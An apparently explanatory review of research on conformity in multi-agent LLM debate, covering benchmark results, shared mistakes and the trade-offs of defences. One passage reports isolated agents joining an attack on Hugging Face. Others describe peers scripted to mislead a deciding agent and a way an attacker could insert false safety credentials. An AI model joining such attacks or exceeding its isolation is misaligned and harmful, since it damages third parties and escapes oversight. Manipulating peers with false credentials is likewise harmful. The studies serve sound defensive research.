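| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

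Wynn and colleagues emphasise that debate can do harm even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Their best evidence comes from the group of two Llamas and one Mistral, which lost 7 to 8 points on every test. The group of two GPT-4o minis and one Mistral lost at most 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

Debate helped most when a strong model could correct weaker ones. The group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU but finished 19 points below GPT-4o mini's solo score of 82.6 per cent.

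During the debates, agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two agents had given it. This fits the results with scripted peers, but some of the changes might have happened anyway, because there was no control group that revised its answers without seeing peers' responses.

Wynn and colleagues did not vary difficulty within a test, but comparing their tests suggests that difficulty isn't the only thing that matters. Mistral alone was right about 34 per cent of the time on both MMLU and GSM8K, but debate among three Mistrals lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on MMLU and raised it by 2.8 on GSM8K. An agent can check each step of a peer's arithmetic, which may explain the difference. The tests also differ in format, since MMLU offers four options and GSM8K offers none.

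### Debate compared with answering again

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, included the control the earlier experiment lacked. They gave each question to ten copies of one model, which answered alone and then revised twice. In the debate condition, each copy saw its own previous answer and those of the other nine, with their stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own. Both conditions ended with a vote.

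The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tests were GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into school math problems, and MMLU-Hard, 100 questions from five difficult MMLU subjects. The table gives accuracy after self-correction, then after debate.

| Model and test | Average agent | Team's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 54.0% → 56.1% | 61.0% → 58.8% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 32.2% → 36.9% | 41.0% → 39.3% |
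| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 37.3% → 14.4% | 48.3% → 20.7% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 62.2% → 59.9% | 66.7% → 60.7% |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 42.4% → 43.8% | 47.7% → 45.0% |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 63.5% → 59.0% | 65.3% → 62.0% |

The team's vote was less accurate after debate in all six cases, although neither of Llama's differences was statistically significant. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens.

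In three of the six cases, debate made the average agent more accurate but the team less accurate. A vote can correct mistakes only if the agents disagree, and debate made their answers more alike. On GSM-Hard, an average of 73.0 per cent of Qwen agents gave their team's most common answer after self-correction, compared with 83.5 per cent after debate. Voting therefore made the team 7.0 points more accurate than its average agent after self-correction, but only 2.7 points more accurate after debate. A group can lose accuracy in this way even if its members seldom abandon a right answer because of their peers. In the last round on GSM-Hard, Qwen agents dropped 6.9 per cent of their right answers in debate and 6.2 per cent without peers.

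On GSM-Hard, the peers' reasoning seems to have confused Ministral's agents rather than persuaded them to conform. In the last round of debate, the agents dropped 70 per cent of their correct answers, but they also agreed with one another less than they did after self-correction.

Bertalanič and Fortuna report that up to 85.5 per cent of agents in these teams matched the most common answer among their peers, a measure they call sycophancy. It appears to include agents that already held that answer, so it is not a conformity rate. In another experiment with Qwen3 8B, which reasons at length before answering, 97.4 per cent of agents matched their peers' most common answer on MMLU-Hard in the last round, but only 2.2 per cent changed their answer in that round.

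### The losses in college physics

The largest losses on MMLU-Hard were in college physics, where debate scored 20.8 points below self-correction for Llama, 12.5 for Qwen and 2.1 for Ministral. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that long quantitative reasoning is fragile because agents adopt a mistaken step from a confident peer and lose the rest of their argument.

The physics results do not show that debate does more harm on harder questions. There are too few of them, since the percentages imply that the sample contained only 16 physics questions, which each team answered three times. Llama's loss amounts to ten answers out of 48, Qwen's to six and Ministral's to one. Physics was also the subject in which each model did best after self-correction, at 85.4 per cent for Qwen and Ministral and 60.4 per cent for Llama. Llama did worst in college mathematics, at 22.2 per cent, and debate raised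 that score by 2.2 points. If anything, the models lost most in the subject where they had the most right answers. The experiment did not vary difficulty in any controlled way.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also report two cases where debate helped. Ten copies of Qwen3 8B scored 90 per cent on MMLU-Hard after debate and 87 per cent after self-correction, but with 100 questions, that three-point gap could easily be due to chance. A team of five Llamas and five Ministrals scored 62.0 per cent on GSM-Hard after debate and 50.0 per cent after self-correction. Its debate score was also well above what ten copies of either model achieved in debate. On MMLU-Hard, however, the same team did worse after debate (48.0 per cent) than after self-correction (54.5 per cent). These are preliminary results from two pairings of models, but they show that a group of small models can benefit from debate on a hard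 test.

### How often do agents make the same mistakes?

Shared mistakes make a group less useful, and copies of one model share many. A single Qwen agent solved 25.6 per cent of the GSM-Hard problems on its first attempt. If ten copies had failed independently, at least one would have been right on about 95 per cent of the problems, but the actual figure was only 39.7 per cent.

Models from different families also share mistakes. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 small models a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and asked them whether the solution was right. The best judge, Phi-4, was correct 89.55 per cent of the time. The researchers then took the majority verdict of every possible jury of three from the five best judges. The best jury was correct 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone.

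That jury consisted of Phi-4, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 96.8 per cent of the time. According to the published accuracies, the majority was wrong on 10.39 of every 100 verdicts, and the three judges made 32.19 individual mistakes in total. The majority is wrong only when at least two judges are wrong, so at least 20.78 of the 32.19 mistakes, or about 65 per cent, coincided with another judge's mistake. Independent judges would have shared only about 20 per cent of their mistakes.

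The figure probably overstates how often unrelated models make the same mistake, because two of the three judges belong to the Phi-4 family. A program also decided which verdicts were correct, and if it misread an unusual number or formula, all the judges that were right would seem to have made the same mistake. Checking a solution against a reference is also easier than answering the question, so the overlap on ordinary questions may differ. Laddha and colleagues did not report how the overlap changes with difficulty, although that matters a great deal for an agent near its limit.

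Laddha and colleagues also had the judges debate. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. No debate did better than its strongest member alone. Three copies of Qwen3 4B scored 87.04 per cent, while one copy alone scored 87.81. The best mixed group scored 84.52 per cent, 3.29 points below its strongest member, though part of that gap comes from including weaker judges. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of right or wrong gives the agents little to discuss, so criticism can spread a confident mistake. The debate results do not separate easy cases from hard ones.

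### Debate on puzzles of increasing size

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave agents logic puzzles of varying difficulty. Every character in a puzzle is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either), and the agents had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. Puzzles with more characters are harder because they need longer chains of reasoning.

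Most teams had three agents, usually small models from different companies. Each agent first assigned all the roles on its own. The agents then discussed one character at a time, each revising its judgment of that character before moving on, and the team took a majority vote on each role. The table shows how often the majority vote was right for every role.

| Characters | Before debate | After debate | Gain in points |
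|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 52.0 |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 40.7 |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 32.7 |

In this experiment, debate improved accuracy on puzzles of every size, but less on the harder ones. The gain was 63 per cent of the possible improvement with four characters and 34 per cent with eight.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the peers. The agents worked through the puzzle step by step in the debate, and no agent worked through the same steps alone for comparison. A stronger model, such as GPT-5, also decided any role on which the team had no majority. Its decisions cannot explain the whole gain, because the individual agents improved too, from 35.3 to 77.1 per cent on the smallest puzzles and from 22.7 to 44.9 per cent on the largest.

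Wu and colleagues conclude that majority pressure suppresses independent correction. When it began a round in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer 34.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.0 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 3.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These agents had made the mistake themselves, so the rates measure how often an agent corrects an error it shares with the group, not how often a correct agent gives in. Flash-Lite, the weaker model, may also have a low rate simply because it could not solve the puzzle. Agents in a correct minority were more likely to end the round with the right answer than agents in a wrong minority, which suggests that dissenters did not all simply adopt the majority's answer.

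Teams that disagreed at the start tended to do better. In a regression over 745 puzzles, teams without a clear majority on some of the first answers finished with about 8.5 percentage points more of the roles right, after accounting for initial accuracy and puzzle size. This fits the finding that teams of identical agents lose accuracy as their answers converge, though the regression cannot show that disagreement caused the improvement.

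### One agent deciding for a user

In many systems, one agent consults others and then answers the user, without a vote. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with one deciding agent and five live peers in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. The experimenters told some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer, while the rest tried to answer correctly. The peers generated their reasoning live, but the experimenters still controlled how many were wrong.

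All six agents in the main experiment ran on the same model. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on the science and engineering questions of MMLU-Pro.

| Misleading peers | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peers at all | 46.8% | 54.1% | 42.2% | 37.3% |
| None of five | 53.8% | 58.7% | 42.5% | 38.2% |
| One of five | 51.0% | 57.7% | 42.8% | 37.8% |
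| Two of five | 47.8% | 54.3% | 40.8% | 34.2% |
| Three of five | 41.2% | 36.2% | 26.5% | 20.3% |
| Five of five | 19.5% | 15.2% | 8.3% | 0.5% |

Honest peers raised accuracy, though only GPT-4o and Claude gained more than one percentage point. Two misleading peers cancelled most or all of that gain, and accuracy fell sharply once misleading peers were the majority. These figures include questions the agent would have got wrong alone, so they are not conformity rates.

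The instructions probably made the agent more compliant. They required it to answer from the other agents' responses, to combine everyone's views into one conclusion and not to explain itself. When all five peers give the same answer, an agent that follows these instructions literally has little choice but to repeat it. Ko and colleagues found similar susceptibility in a model that reasons before answering, so the ban on explanations is unlikely to account for all of the compliance.

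Ko and colleagues' results for different subjects allow a rough comparison by difficulty, although the study was not designed to vary it. All six models they tested were more accurate alone on social science than on science and engineering. When all five peers were misleading, GPT-4o's accuracy in social science was 57 per cent of its solo level, against 42 per cent in science and engineering. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the figures were 53 and 28 per cent. Five of the six models lost a larger share of their accuracy in the harder subject, as models tended to do with scripted peers. The sixth, Gemma 3 12B, got almost nothing right in either subject. The subjects also differ in content, and lucky guesses could explain a small part of the gap.

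The quality and length of an argument also mattered. Three misleading peers running on Qwen2.5 14B misled a deciding agent on Qwen2.5 7B more than three running on its own model did. In another experiment, only one peer was misleading, and its argument ranged from one sentence to three paragraphs. On questions about short passages that contained the answer, the longer argument lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by about 10 points. Experiments in which scripted peers give only an answer letter may therefore underestimate how persuasive a capable but mistaken agent can be.

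### Whole populations

Research on larger populations of agents mostly concerns opinions and choices rather than questions with right answers. De Marzo and colleagues wrote about collective misalignment in May 2026, and Magistrali and Shani wrote in August 2026 about committed minorities, small groups that hold one position whatever the others do. This work is relevant to how a view spreads and whether a few determined agents can shift a population, but it provides little evidence about whether agents conform more near the limit of their competence.

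Agents have also coordinated outside laboratory studies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face that July. However, the incident does not measure the effect of difficulty.

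## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A defence that only makes an agent less likely to change its answer appears to work when tested with peers that are always wrong. Hussain and Nielbo therefore tested six defences on their 23 models with both wrong and correct peers.

### Six defences, scored twice

The first two methods come from Zhu and colleagues and the next two from Weng and colleagues. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the last two themselves.

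- Devil's Advocate has one of the four peers give a wrong answer that differs from what the other three say.
- Question Distillation tells the model to focus on the question and ignore how the other assistants framed their answers.
- Empowered Persona describes the model as a confident, independent expert who does not defer to others just because they agree.
- Reflection tells the model to reconsider the question on its own merits before answering.
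- Anchored Reconsideration tells the model to change its answer only if it can name a specific reason why the others are right.
- Reasoning-first asks the model to work through the question step by step before it answers.

The first five demand an immediate answer. The table shows how much each method changed resistance, then receptivity, in percentage points.

| Method | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
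|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
| Reasoning-first | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

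Whenever one of the first five methods clearly raised resistance, it also clearly lowered receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo designed Anchored Reconsideration to improve both, but on MMLU it lowered receptivity by more than two points for each point it raised resistance.

When resistance was plotted against receptivity, the five methods and the condition without any method fell close to a straight line on each test (R² between 0.80 and 0.90), which the paper calls a frontier. The slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other tests, so averaging over different models did not create the pattern. The line is only approximate, though. On MMLU, Question Distillation lies about 2 points of resistance above it and lost the least receptivity per point of resistance gained, about 1.1 points.

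Zhu and colleagues' original Question Distillation replaced the separate replies with a one-sentence summary, but Hussain and Nielbo's version kept all four replies in the prompt and added an instruction. Their result therefore doesn't show whether removing the repetition would also lower receptivity.

The trade-off makes sense if telling a model to stand firm works like adding a constant to the log-odds of its own answer. The instruction contains no information about the question, so it strengthens right and wrong answers alike.

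Whether the trade is worth making depends on the peers. Suppose a method raises resistance by R and lowers receptivity by B. If p is the agent's solo accuracy and q the probability that a unanimous group is right, the method improves accuracy only if

q / (1 − q) < [p / (1 − p)] × (R / B)

If the group is equally likely to be right whether or not the agent is, as assumed earlier, Reflection helps on MMLU when the group is right less than about 60 per cent of the time. The threshold is 23 per cent on GPQA and 11 per cent on SimpleQA. On GPQA, an agent whose group falls below that threshold would do even better to ignore it. Even on MMLU, Reflection beats both listening normally and ignoring the group only when the group is right between about 53 and 60 per cent of the time. Instructions to stand firm therefore do the most harm on hard tests.

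### When reasoning helps

Reasoning-first was the only method that raised both resistance and receptivity, and the gains were clear only in the MMLU subjects whose answers a model can usually derive. In those subjects, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, although the interval for receptivity runs from 0.4 to 19.2. In the recall subjects, neither score clearly changed.

A derivation can improve both because it adds evidence that does not come from the group, and that evidence usually supports the peers only when they are right. On a question with two possible answers, a derivation that is right 97 per cent of the time gives odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of its result. This slightly outweighs the odds of 29.6 to 1 from four independent peers who agree on the other answer and are each right 70 per cent of the time.

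A derivation that is right only 60 per cent of the time gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so it should hardly change what the model believes. Beyond the competence limit, derivations are wrong too often to help, which probably explains why reasoning raised resistance and lowered receptivity on GPQA, much as the instructions did.

As with resistance, some of the gain in receptivity may be unrelated to peers, because the protocol counts mistakes the model fixes by its own reasoning as accepted corrections.

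Qu and colleagues did not find this improvement in both directions with their four smaller models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the rate of harmful revision when peers were unanimously wrong from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent, but it also cut the rate of correction when peers were unanimously right from 52.7 to 32.5 per cent. Asking the models instead to reflect on the conversation after their second answer lowered the two rates to 41.2 and 33.4 per cent. Both methods made the models yield less, but neither made them much better at choosing when to yield. For a model that is right half the time alone, the group accuracy needed to break even stays between 53 and 55 per cent with either method or none.

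Step-by-step reasoning and reflection seem to make models correct fewer of their errors for different reasons. With step-by-step reasoning, the model's first argument stayed in the conversation, and the share of wrong answers that it kept when all its peers were correct rose from 27.4 to 50.3 per cent. Reflection often sent the model back to its first answer. It undid 47.9 per cent of harmful changes and 29.8 per cent of beneficial ones, so it was somewhat selective, but not enough to preserve most of the benefit. The reasoning comparison may exaggerate the loss, because the models also reasoned before their first answer, so the questions they still got wrong were probably harder to correct.

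Hussain and Nielbo advise designers to have an agent complete its derivation before it sees its peers' answers, but in their experiment those answers were already in the prompt when the model began to reason. Qu and colleagues tested something closer to the recommended order, and their models tended to stick with their mistakes. The order may have caused this, but so may the smaller models, the shorter reasoning or the mix of questions.

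Reasoning also halved conformity in the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, but their majorities were always wrong, so the experiments didn't test whether reasoning makes agents less likely to follow a correct majority.

### Blocking only the harmful changes

A system could instead let agents revise freely and then cancel the harmful revisions. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, points out that this is difficult because a revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter for harmful revisions must identify which original answers were right. If the filter relies only on signals from the model, its accuracy is limited by how well those signals distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

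Hu measured these signals by AUROC, the probability that a filter ranks a random harmful revision above a random beneficial one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Across six model families, the best available signal of whether the first answer was right scored between 0.64 and 0.89. Its score did not keep improving with model size among Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. A classifier given the model's written reasons for changing its answer scored 0.46, no better than chance.

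An imperfect filter can still be useful. If the scores of harmful and beneficial revisions follow normal curves of equal width, a filter with an AUROC of 0.80 can block 80 per cent of the harmful revisions while blocking about 36 per cent of the beneficial ones. Blocking 95 per cent of the harmful revisions would also block about 68 per cent of the beneficial ones. This is consistent with Hu's own confidence filter, which had to block most of the beneficial revisions to catch about 95 per cent of the harmful ones.

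Hu also altered the models' internal activations along a direction associated with being correct. This changed how often the models revised, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together. Even with access to the models' internals, this technique did not selectively filter out harmful revisions.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) describes a related approach in which a prediction model ranks cases by their risk of harmful conformity. The riskiest cases get an extra instruction to change an answer only for independent reasons. This could avoid the instruction's drawbacks in low-risk cases. But the prediction model has to distinguish harmful changes from beneficial ones, so it faces the same difficulty as Hu's filters unless it has information that the answering model lacks.

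DEAR, a method from *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), appears to avoid the trade-off. It regulates the relationships between agents during a debate. The table compares it with ordinary debate among agents running on Qwen3 8B. Conformity is harmful when a correct agent in the minority adopts the majority's wrong answer, and beneficial when a wrong agent in the minority adopts the majority's correct answer.

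| Test | Harmful conformity | Beneficial conformity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 43.3% → 12.5% | 65.2% → 84.2% | 93.5% → 94.0% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 51.4% → 18.3% | 73.9% → 82.5% | 76.3% → 85.0% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 22.5% → 14.2% | 74.5% → 94.5% | 90.0% → 93.3% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 41.7% → 18.3% | 79.3% → 86.7% | 68.8% → 80.8% |

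These results don't contradict Hussain and Nielbo's frontier, which applies to scripted peers that give an answer without useful reasons. Agents in a debate can give arguments, which may help other agents tell a right majority from a wrong one. However, the evidence comes from only one small model. On GSM8K, large changes in both conformity rates raised accuracy by only half a point, which suggests that the rates were calculated from few cases.

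Another possible defence is to train models to tell reliable peers from misleading ones, which *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) does with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outcomes. This could avoid the trade-off if something about a peer, such as its record, predicts when it is right. A model has no such information to learn from when four unfamiliar peers each give only the letter of an answer.

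### Dissenters who are wrong and dissenters who are right

Zhu and colleagues based Devil's Advocate on the idea that any break in a group's unanimity encourages independent judgment. They added a participant who gave a different wrong answer, and models then kept more of their correct answers. The effect was strongest in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which conformed most to begin with, and weaker in Mistral and Qwen2.

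They also tried the method on sycophancy by putting a second wrong answer beside the one the user believed. Sycophantic answers from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B fell from 25.2 to 12.4 per cent. But a message with two competing answers may sound less certain, so this is weak evidence that dissent itself helped.

Hussain and Nielbo found little benefit when one of four peers dissented with a different wrong answer. Average resistance on MMLU rose by 1.5 points, with an interval that includes zero, and resistance fell in 14 of the 23 models. When the dissenter gave the correct answer instead, conformity was 7.5 points lower than with four wrong peers. The other three peers gave the same wrong answer in both versions, so the dissenter's answer seems to matter more than the disagreement itself.

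Hussain and Nielbo may have reached a different result from Zhu and colleagues because they used larger models, or because they replaced a member of the group with a dissenter, whereas Zhu and colleagues added one. Zhu and colleagues also tested only wrong majorities, so they could not detect the loss of receptivity, which Hussain and Nielbo measured at 3.7 points on MMLU. The loss probably occurs because the devil's advocate also contradicts the group when it is correct.

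A correct dissenter is not a complete solution either. In the study by Soffer and colleagues, one correct peer among seven made no difference on average. The table shows the effect of adding more correct peers. The averages cover eight of the study's nine tasks.

| Model size | No correct peer | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 to 72 billion parameters | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
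| 7 to 14 billion parameters | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% | not given |

A designer can't ensure that a dissenter is right without already knowing the answer, but can include agents that are likely to make different mistakes, in the hope that one will be right when the others are wrong. Hu found that a unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one, but the panels were scripted, so the experiment did not test a way of producing diverse peers. When Hu mixed different models in live groups, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 60 to 66 per cent, below the 71 to 77 per cent of the best member.

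### Group labels and safety credentials

A correct dissenter can make a model more likely to conform to a wrong answer if the prompt presents the dissenter as an outsider. Soffer and colleagues compared three divisions: the arbitrary blue versus green groups, AI assistants versus humans, and the model's own family versus GPT models. In some conditions, the fourth of the seven peers gave the correct answer while the rest agreed on a wrong one. With no labels and no correct peer, conformity was 13.3 per cent.

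| Who formed the wrong majority | No correct peer | Correct peer from the model's group | Correct peer from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, the model's group | 16.4% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| Green | 4.2% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| AI assistants, the model's group | 17.4% | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Humans | 11.8% | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| The model's own family | 16.4% | 15.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT models | 6.9% | 3.2% | 7.1% |

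A correct peer from the majority's own group made little difference, but one from the opposite group strengthened the models' existing tendency to follow their own group's mistake more often and the other group's mistake less often. This is possibly because a single different label makes the division between groups more noticeable, while seven identical labels give the model nothing to compare.

The result on human dissent is the most relevant to safety. When a lone human gave the correct answer against six AI assistants, models followed the assistants slightly more often than when no human took part. Soffer and colleagues give the example of a human reviewer who objects to a code change after several AI reviewers have approved it. The experiment was much simpler, since the human gave only an answer letter and had no authority to decide.

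When the models reasoned before answering, a correct outsider no longer raised conformity to a model's own group (8.0 per cent on average, against 8.1 without one). The only clear effect left on average was that a correct peer from the model's own group reduced conformity to a wrong majority of outsiders.

Soffer and colleagues then replaced the groups with safety credentials, describing some peers as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" and the others as not. When the prompt did not mention the model's own status, a wrong majority with the credential raised conformity from 13.3 to 19.6 per cent, and one without it lowered conformity to 6.2 per cent. When the model had the credential too, conformity was 23.5 per cent with a credentialed majority and about 3 per cent with an uncredentialed one. Adding a correct peer without the credential to the wrong, credentialed majority raised conformity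 from 23.5 to 35.8 per cent, the highest rate in the study.

Trusting some sources more than others is reasonable, but the credentials concerned safety, and the questions were about science and logic. A model could sensibly ignore a peer without the credential, but moving away from that peer's answer makes sense only if the "unaligned" label implies that the peer is usually wrong. In a real system, an attacker who could insert one false sentence about credentials might both strengthen a wrong majority and discredit the agent that was right.

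### What can a designer do?

The table marks each recommendation as tested if an experiment measured its effect, inferred if it follows from experiments on something else, and untested if it is only a prediction. None of these experiments took place in a deployed system.

| Recommendation | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collect all answers before agents see one another | Tested in part | Later answers can still converge |
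| Vote on the first answers without discussion | Tested | Agents lose useful corrections |
| Let agents reason where they can derive the answer | Tested, with mixed results | More computation and sometimes lower receptivity |
| Check answers with tools | Tested in one weak form | Extra time, and checks can miss errors |
| Check answers by retrieval | Untested | A bad source can mislead the agent |
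| Verify labels and credentials | Inferred | Genuine labels can still bias agents |
| Match the amount of exchange to the difficulty | Inferred | The system must estimate difficulty |

The best argument for collecting agents' answers before they see one another's is that disagreement shows where the group may be wrong. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether 600 pieces of code were correct. The models first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. When they split four to three, the majority was right 65.3 per cent of the time, compared with 85.5 per cent otherwise.

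One round of debate removed most of this warning. Among the 291 pieces of code with usable verdicts in every round, the share judged unanimously rose from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. After three rounds, every wrong decision was unanimous. The judges converged even though they did not know which peer had given which verdict. Asking them to reconsider without seeing their peers' verdicts produced 79.6 per cent of the same rise, so most of the convergence did not depend on social influence. A designer should therefore save the judges' first answers before any second attempt, with or without discussion.

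Voting on those answers is the simplest alternative to debate. Wynn and colleagues found that debate did worse than an initial vote in most of their comparisons, and Shu's three rounds of debate used four times as many judgments per piece of code but barely changed accuracy. Shu also cites work by Choi and colleagues that attributes most of the gains from debate to the vote. But voting doesn't let a stronger agent correct the others, and it can't fix a mistake that most agents share.

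Tools could provide independent evidence, which an instruction does not. Hussain and Nielbo predict that a tool call or a retrieved document would raise both resistance and receptivity, even where models can't complete a derivation, but they did not test this. Shu tested a limited kind of tool check by running each piece of code on a fifth of its test cases and substituting the result for one judge's vote. On the 98 pieces of code that split the judges four to three, accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 points, though the interval (−1.1 to 12.6) includes zero. Over all 600 pieces, the gain was about one point, because replacing one of seven votes can change the majority only when the split is four to three.

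On all 291 pieces of code, Shu replaced each of the seven judges in turn with the check, which gives 2,037 cases. The check corrected eight decisions before debate and none afterwards. Giving the test result more than one vote might correct more decisions, but it could also lead the panel to approve code with errors that the tests don't cover.

A further risk of retrieval is that the retrieved document can itself mislead the agent, since it is text in the prompt just as a peer's message is. In Hu and Qu's experiment, a wrong answer inside a supposed reference overturned most correct answers. Retrieval should help only if the source is usually right and its mistakes differ from the peers'.

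Soffer and colleagues recommend authenticating identities outside the model, because a model can't verify a credential from a sentence in its prompt. Authentication would stop false claims, but a true label could still bias the model. Removing labels that the task doesn't need would address that bias more directly. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) found that agents treat their own earlier answers differently from those of peers, and supports a similar measure, anonymising the answers in a debate. But removing labels doesn't always protect against error, since Soffer and colleagues' models conformed more to unlabelled peers than to those labelled as outsiders. Their study also did not measure how labels affect the acceptance of correct answers.

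The case for matching exchange to difficulty is that exchange corrects some wrong answers but also turns some right ones wrong. On easy questions, agents have few mistakes to correct, so a vote is usually enough. Near the competence limit, the system should keep the first answers and check the disputed ones before agents discuss them. Beyond the limit, exchange can help a lot if some peers know something the others don't, but if they share the same mistake, it mainly makes that mistake look more certain. Among Hu's live groups on TruthfulQA, those that began mostly wrong reached the right consensus at most 32 per cent of the time, compared with at least 71 per cent for those that began mostly right.

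To apply this rule, a system must estimate a question's difficulty without knowing the answer. Disagreement among first answers is easy to measure, but it fails as an estimate when agents all start with the same wrong answer. A system could also use the past error rate for each kind of task, or run occasional outside checks on unanimous answers.
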